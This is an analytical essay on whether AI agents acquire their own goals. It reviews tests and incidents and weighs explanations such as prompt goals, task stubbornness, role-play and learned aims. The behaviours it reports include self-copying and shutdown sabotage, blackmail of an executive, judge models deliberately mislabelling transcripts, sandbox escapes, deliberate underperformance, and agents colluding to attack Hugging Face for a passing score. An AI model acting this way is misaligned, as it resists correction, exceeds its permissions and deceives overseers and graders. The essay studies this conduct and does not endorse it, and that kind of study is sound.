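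The measurements of reward-seeking are compatible with this account. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader by 33 points before Redwood's training raised the figure to 86, and o3's early checkpoint already had a gap of 16 points on the task with the promise. But both models had already been through some reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show how much of the gap came from pretraining alone. The small agents that learned to plan in Sokoban had no pretraining, which shows that reward can produce goal-directed behavior without it. For language models, the question is still open, and a contrastive measurement on a model that has only been pretrained would help answer it. A gap close to zero would mean that reinforcement learning is mostly responsible for the reward-seeking, while a substantial gap would mean that developers could look for a model's likely future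 aims before they begin to reward it.

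## Evidence from autonomous agents in tests and in use

A model that tends to favor what its grader rewards on a short coding exercise may act differently when it has real tools, hours to work and obstacles to overcome. Researchers have staged such situations since 2024, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also described agents that misbehaved outside staged scenarios.

### Four readings of one action

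If an agent running a renewable-energy project learned that its company would replace it and copied itself to another server, four explanations would fit its behavior.

| Reading | Why the agent copied itself | What would support this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Goal stated in the prompt | The prompt told it to finish the project at any cost | It stops when researchers remove that instruction |
| Stubborn pursuit of the task | It treated replacement as one more obstacle to its work | It stops once the task is done, or when it has a permitted way to give up |
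| Role | The prompt read like a story about an AI that escapes | Its behavior changes when researchers change the character or the story |
| Persistent goal acquired in training | It tries to stay in operation whatever its task | It does the same across unrelated tasks, characters and settings, even when this harms the task |

The readings can overlap. If training gives a model a lasting character, as in the persona selection model, that character's values are also acquired goals. "Role" here means only a part that the prompt supplies.

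### Early tests and how people retold them

Apollo Research ran tests much like this example in 2024. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights to another server, then lied about it to researchers posing as its developers. The tests used forceful instructions. Quanta Magazine quotes a prompt that set the goal of spreading renewable energy and added, "Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all cost." A company email then said that the company had dropped this goal and would shut the model down, and indicated how the model could copy itself.

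The goal in the prompt is enough to explain the copying. The test shows that a model can work out that staying in operation would help it achieve its goal, as the instrumental convergence argument would lead us to expect, but the researchers had supplied the goal, the threat and the opportunity.

Quanta Magazine criticizes well-known speakers for leaving such details out. Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience in 2025 about a chatbot that had copied itself. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so the Apollo prompt may not be the one behind his story. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied about being a robot. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone,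 given it an account and a false name, and prompted it when it lost track of its reasoning. OpenAI's account of the test left out these prompts and interventions.

These corrections matter because without the prompt, an audience can't tell an assigned goal from an acquired one. But the article also concludes that current systems show no evidence of having developed their own goals, and that the stories amount to marketing. That goes too far even on the evidence of the 2024 tests. Apollo also reported rare cases of scheming when the prompt lacked the forceful wording. In some, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly on a test to remain helpful, an aim it had acquired in training.

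In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested models without giving them any grand goal. OpenAI's o3 worked through simple math problems and learned partway through that its computer would shut down. It sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in 7 of 100. That one sentence made such a large difference suggests that o3 was persisting with its task and treated shutdown as an obstacle unless told otherwise. The seven runs in which it disobeyed the instruction are harder to explain. It would help to test a shutdown that comes after the last problem, because a model that resists only in order to finish the problems should not resist then.

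In scenarios Anthropic tested in 2025, an agent with access to a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. Some models did so even when the replacement didn't threaten any goal in the prompt, so an assigned goal can't be the whole explanation. However, the researchers had arranged the story so that blackmail was the obvious next step, so the models could plausibly have been playing a role. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. A model that was only acting out a story would have had little reason to behave better once it recognized the story as fiction.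 It may instead have behaved better because it thought it was being tested.

### The scenarios of summer 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up those experiments with new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and used another model to classify the results. Because they adjusted the scenarios against particular models until they found failures, the rates can't be used to rank models or estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The rates are also very uncertain with only 20 runs. Under the researchers' 95 percent interval, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 percent.

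In one scenario, an agent works for an AI company about to run an experiment on a model's capacity for introspection. The agent has objected, and the project lead has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Eleven other models acted covertly in only one of their 220 combined runs, though many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs.

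A role might explain this behavior better than an assigned goal or stubbornness, which do not fit it well because the agents were working against their assignment. The prompt described Gemini as the team's unofficial technical leader after two months on the project, and the files included objections that it had supposedly written. A model continuing that character would be likely to object too. Gemini also mentioned more often than any other model that it might be in a test (12 of 20 runs), but covert sabotage was only slightly more common in those runs (7 of 12) than in the rest (4 of 8). A useful next experiment would be to remove the earlier objections and check whether the model still interferes.

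Another case comes closer to showing a goal of survival. The prompt told a Gemini agent to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, the agent made a public backup of its memory files. Asked to remove it, the agent took down the visible request for copies and secretly made another, reasoning that it was an autonomous agent and would be "proactive about my own continuity". This went against the prompt and served no assigned task. But the agent based its reasoning on the kind of character it took itself to be, and Lynch and colleagues don't report how often the behavior occurred. The evidence would support an acquired goal of survival only if the same model also protected itself when the prompt described it as an ordinary spreadsheet assistant.

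Other results look less like stable goals. In a scenario about a startup founder who was hiding a payment to himself, GPT-5.5 altered company records to help him in 13 of 20 runs. It refused in some runs, and in others it secretly warned the investors. If it had a fixed goal of serving the user, or of protecting victims, it should have acted the same way more often. In a scenario about a misleading safety claim, 13 models sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs. In the main example from this scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee make the problem public. Its prompt had told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", which may partly explain its determination.

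### Judges that protect refusals from training

The strongest evidence of an acquired goal comes from a simpler experiment by Lynch and colleagues that varied only the consequences of an answer. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others political surveillance. A second model, acting as a judge, had to label whether the first had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

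1. In the standard version, the prompt said that training would use transcripts with the label "noncompliant" to discourage similar behavior in future models.
2. In the reversed version, training would discourage the behavior in transcripts with the label "compliant".
3. In a third version, the prompt did not mention this consequence.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts in the standard version, 16.7 percent in the reversed version and 27.8 percent when the prompt mentioned no consequence. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut the rate of wrong labels from 74.4 to 3.3 percent. The transcripts and the correct label had not changed, so the judges' expectations about the label's consequence must have affected their answers. In their written reasoning, the judges often acknowledged the refusal and then argued that an honest label would train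 away good behavior.

Nobody had asked the judges to protect refusals, and doing so made their assigned work worse. The behavior also appeared in a longer task, in which a model ran a whole audit and then labeled the result. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 standard runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, while neither did in any reversed run. This resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom described, except that the judges were often protecting future models' conduct rather than their own.

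If this is a goal, though, it is not very strong, because clear instructions often outweigh it. When the researchers defined "noncompliant" more strictly, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7 percent, and it mostly refused to give a label. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2 percent of the time. But under the looser definition, Claude judges still gave the wrong label in 4.4 to 26.7 percent of standard attempts even when they had an explicit option to decline, which a model that simply objected to the task could have used.

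Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels in the original standard version, between 1.1 and 14.4 percent. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so other models might also mislabel transcripts about values of their own. Some judges also suspected that the prompt was an attempt to manipulate them. Despite these limits, varying the consequence distinguishes an acquired preference from an assigned goal much better than reading a dramatic transcript does.

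### Persistence on real work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work autonomously for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The new model often kept looking for a way around those limits. In one case, the user told it to post results only to an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them to a public site. The model spent an hour getting past its restrictions and then posted the results publicly.

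The benchmark's instructions stated the goal, and the model pursued it stubbornly, so a hidden goal isn't needed to explain the episode. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. A model that understood its limits and opposed them would probably have improved less with a better memory. OpenAI reported no serious evasions in the weeks after it restored access, but it gives no rates, and it had changed both the training and the monitoring by then, so it is unclear which change helped.

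In 2026 Anthropic also assessed four incidents in which its models attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Anthropic had said in July that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Reports on AI behavior can therefore be misleadingly reassuring as well as misleadingly alarming.

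To find out what was driving the models, Anthropic's researchers restarted them from points in the original transcripts after changing one detail.

- For Claude Mythos 5, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said so from about 11 to 88 percent at one point. It carried on about as often as before. When a message stated outright that the system was live and real, it abandoned that route every time, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.
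- A reminder of which systems were within its task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came last. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, this fell to 40 percent.
- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It acted against the target in 69 percent of unmodified replays, 23 percent when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and none when its instructions forbade it.
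- An internal research model lost access to its assigned target. When its instructions let it give up without penalty, it did so within four turns every time.

Most of these results suggest that the models were stubbornly pursuing the task. The internal model quit when it could, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its exercise eight times during the original incident. The fading effect of the reminder looks more like momentum than a deliberate plan, since the model's recent actions could override an instruction it had just followed. Mythos 5 may also have been playing a contestant in a simulated exercise, but commitment to the task seems to have distorted how it interpreted its situation. A separate copy, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, while the model had plainly recognized it as real in only about 1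 percent of its original steps.

Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, but found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination or attempts to evade oversight. The experiments support the conclusion about goals, though Anthropic was judging its own models and has asked METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. The behavior can be unsafe even if the motive is narrow. The internal model eventually recognized a real company and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5 percent of replays of up to 10 further actions. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each block of 10 actions, it would have about a one-in-three chance of continuing past 200 actions (0.945^20). If the blocks weren't independent, it might continue indefinitely.

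### Agents that worked for a score

A larger incident at OpenAI is harder to explain by the assigned task alone. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

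The investigators examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared tools or access | 66 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

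Many agents had impossible tasks and had already obtained the required answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they kept looking for ways to make the cheating appear legitimate. They often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Seeking a passing score therefore explains their behavior better than trying to do the task does, much as seeking the grader's approval explained the behavior of the late o3 checkpoint. The agents also aimed their deception mainly at the automated scorer, which fits this explanation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

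Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that could help the others, which a goal of passing one's own test doesn't explain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorized communication to habits that carried over from training agents to work in teams, and says that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent had doubts about an unauthorized action but took it after another agent messaged it to go ahead. That agent's goal came from a message in its context, much as it might have come from a prompt. Other agents refused to take part.

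The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure also depended heavily on the setting. It fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more when OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models. This would fit the if-else mixture that Kokotajlo described, and it is evidence against the model having a goal that it pursues everywhere.

METR relied heavily on AI models to sort a huge volume of text and did not have time to check closely how the motives were classified. The agents' written reasons may also be incomplete. But the incident is hard to dismiss as a company's advertising, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

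### Whether newer models do this more or less

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. A rise in this number would not settle whether the behavior is becoming more common, because the number also depends on how many agents are running, how much they are allowed to do and how closely people look for such incidents.

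Running the same scenarios on several models gives a better comparison. After its incidents, Anthropic built simulations of an exercise with no permitted solution and of ordinary technical tasks that an agent could finish only by crossing a boundary.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
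| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Neither column rises steadily with capability. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model Anthropic compared, and it did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures. But the models differ in training as well as ability, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke them. In the exercise, they took severely harmful actions only when their output described some part of the situation as fake, which was true. A lower rate could therefore mean that a model is more cautious or that it is less likely to treat the situation as a simulation.

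The blackmail scenarios raise the opposite concern, that some of the decline in blackmail since 2025 may depend on models recognizing a well-known test. Lynch and colleagues cite progress in reducing blackmail in later Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not blackmail anyone in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test, the rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent.

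Experiments that change one model's training come closer to identifying a cause. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it further with more tasks that rewarded respecting boundaries, such as accepting that a task was impossible. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same copy, averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left some early tasks of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake.

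Training can also make models behave worse. None of Anthropic's production models carried out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat for reward did so in 38 percent of runs. At OpenAI, probing beyond permitted limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. By contrast, biased reasoning became less common in Claude Opus 5 during reinforcement learning. The effects of more reinforcement learning vary, and seem to depend most on what it rewards.

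In these cases, greater capability makes an agent's disregard for limits more harmful, because the agent can keep going for longer and find routes that its developers overlooked. A weaker model with the same tendency would have given up or failed, as the earlier models did in OpenAI's account of persistence. None of these studies varied capability while holding training fixed, so they don't show whether capability by itself also makes the disregard more likely.
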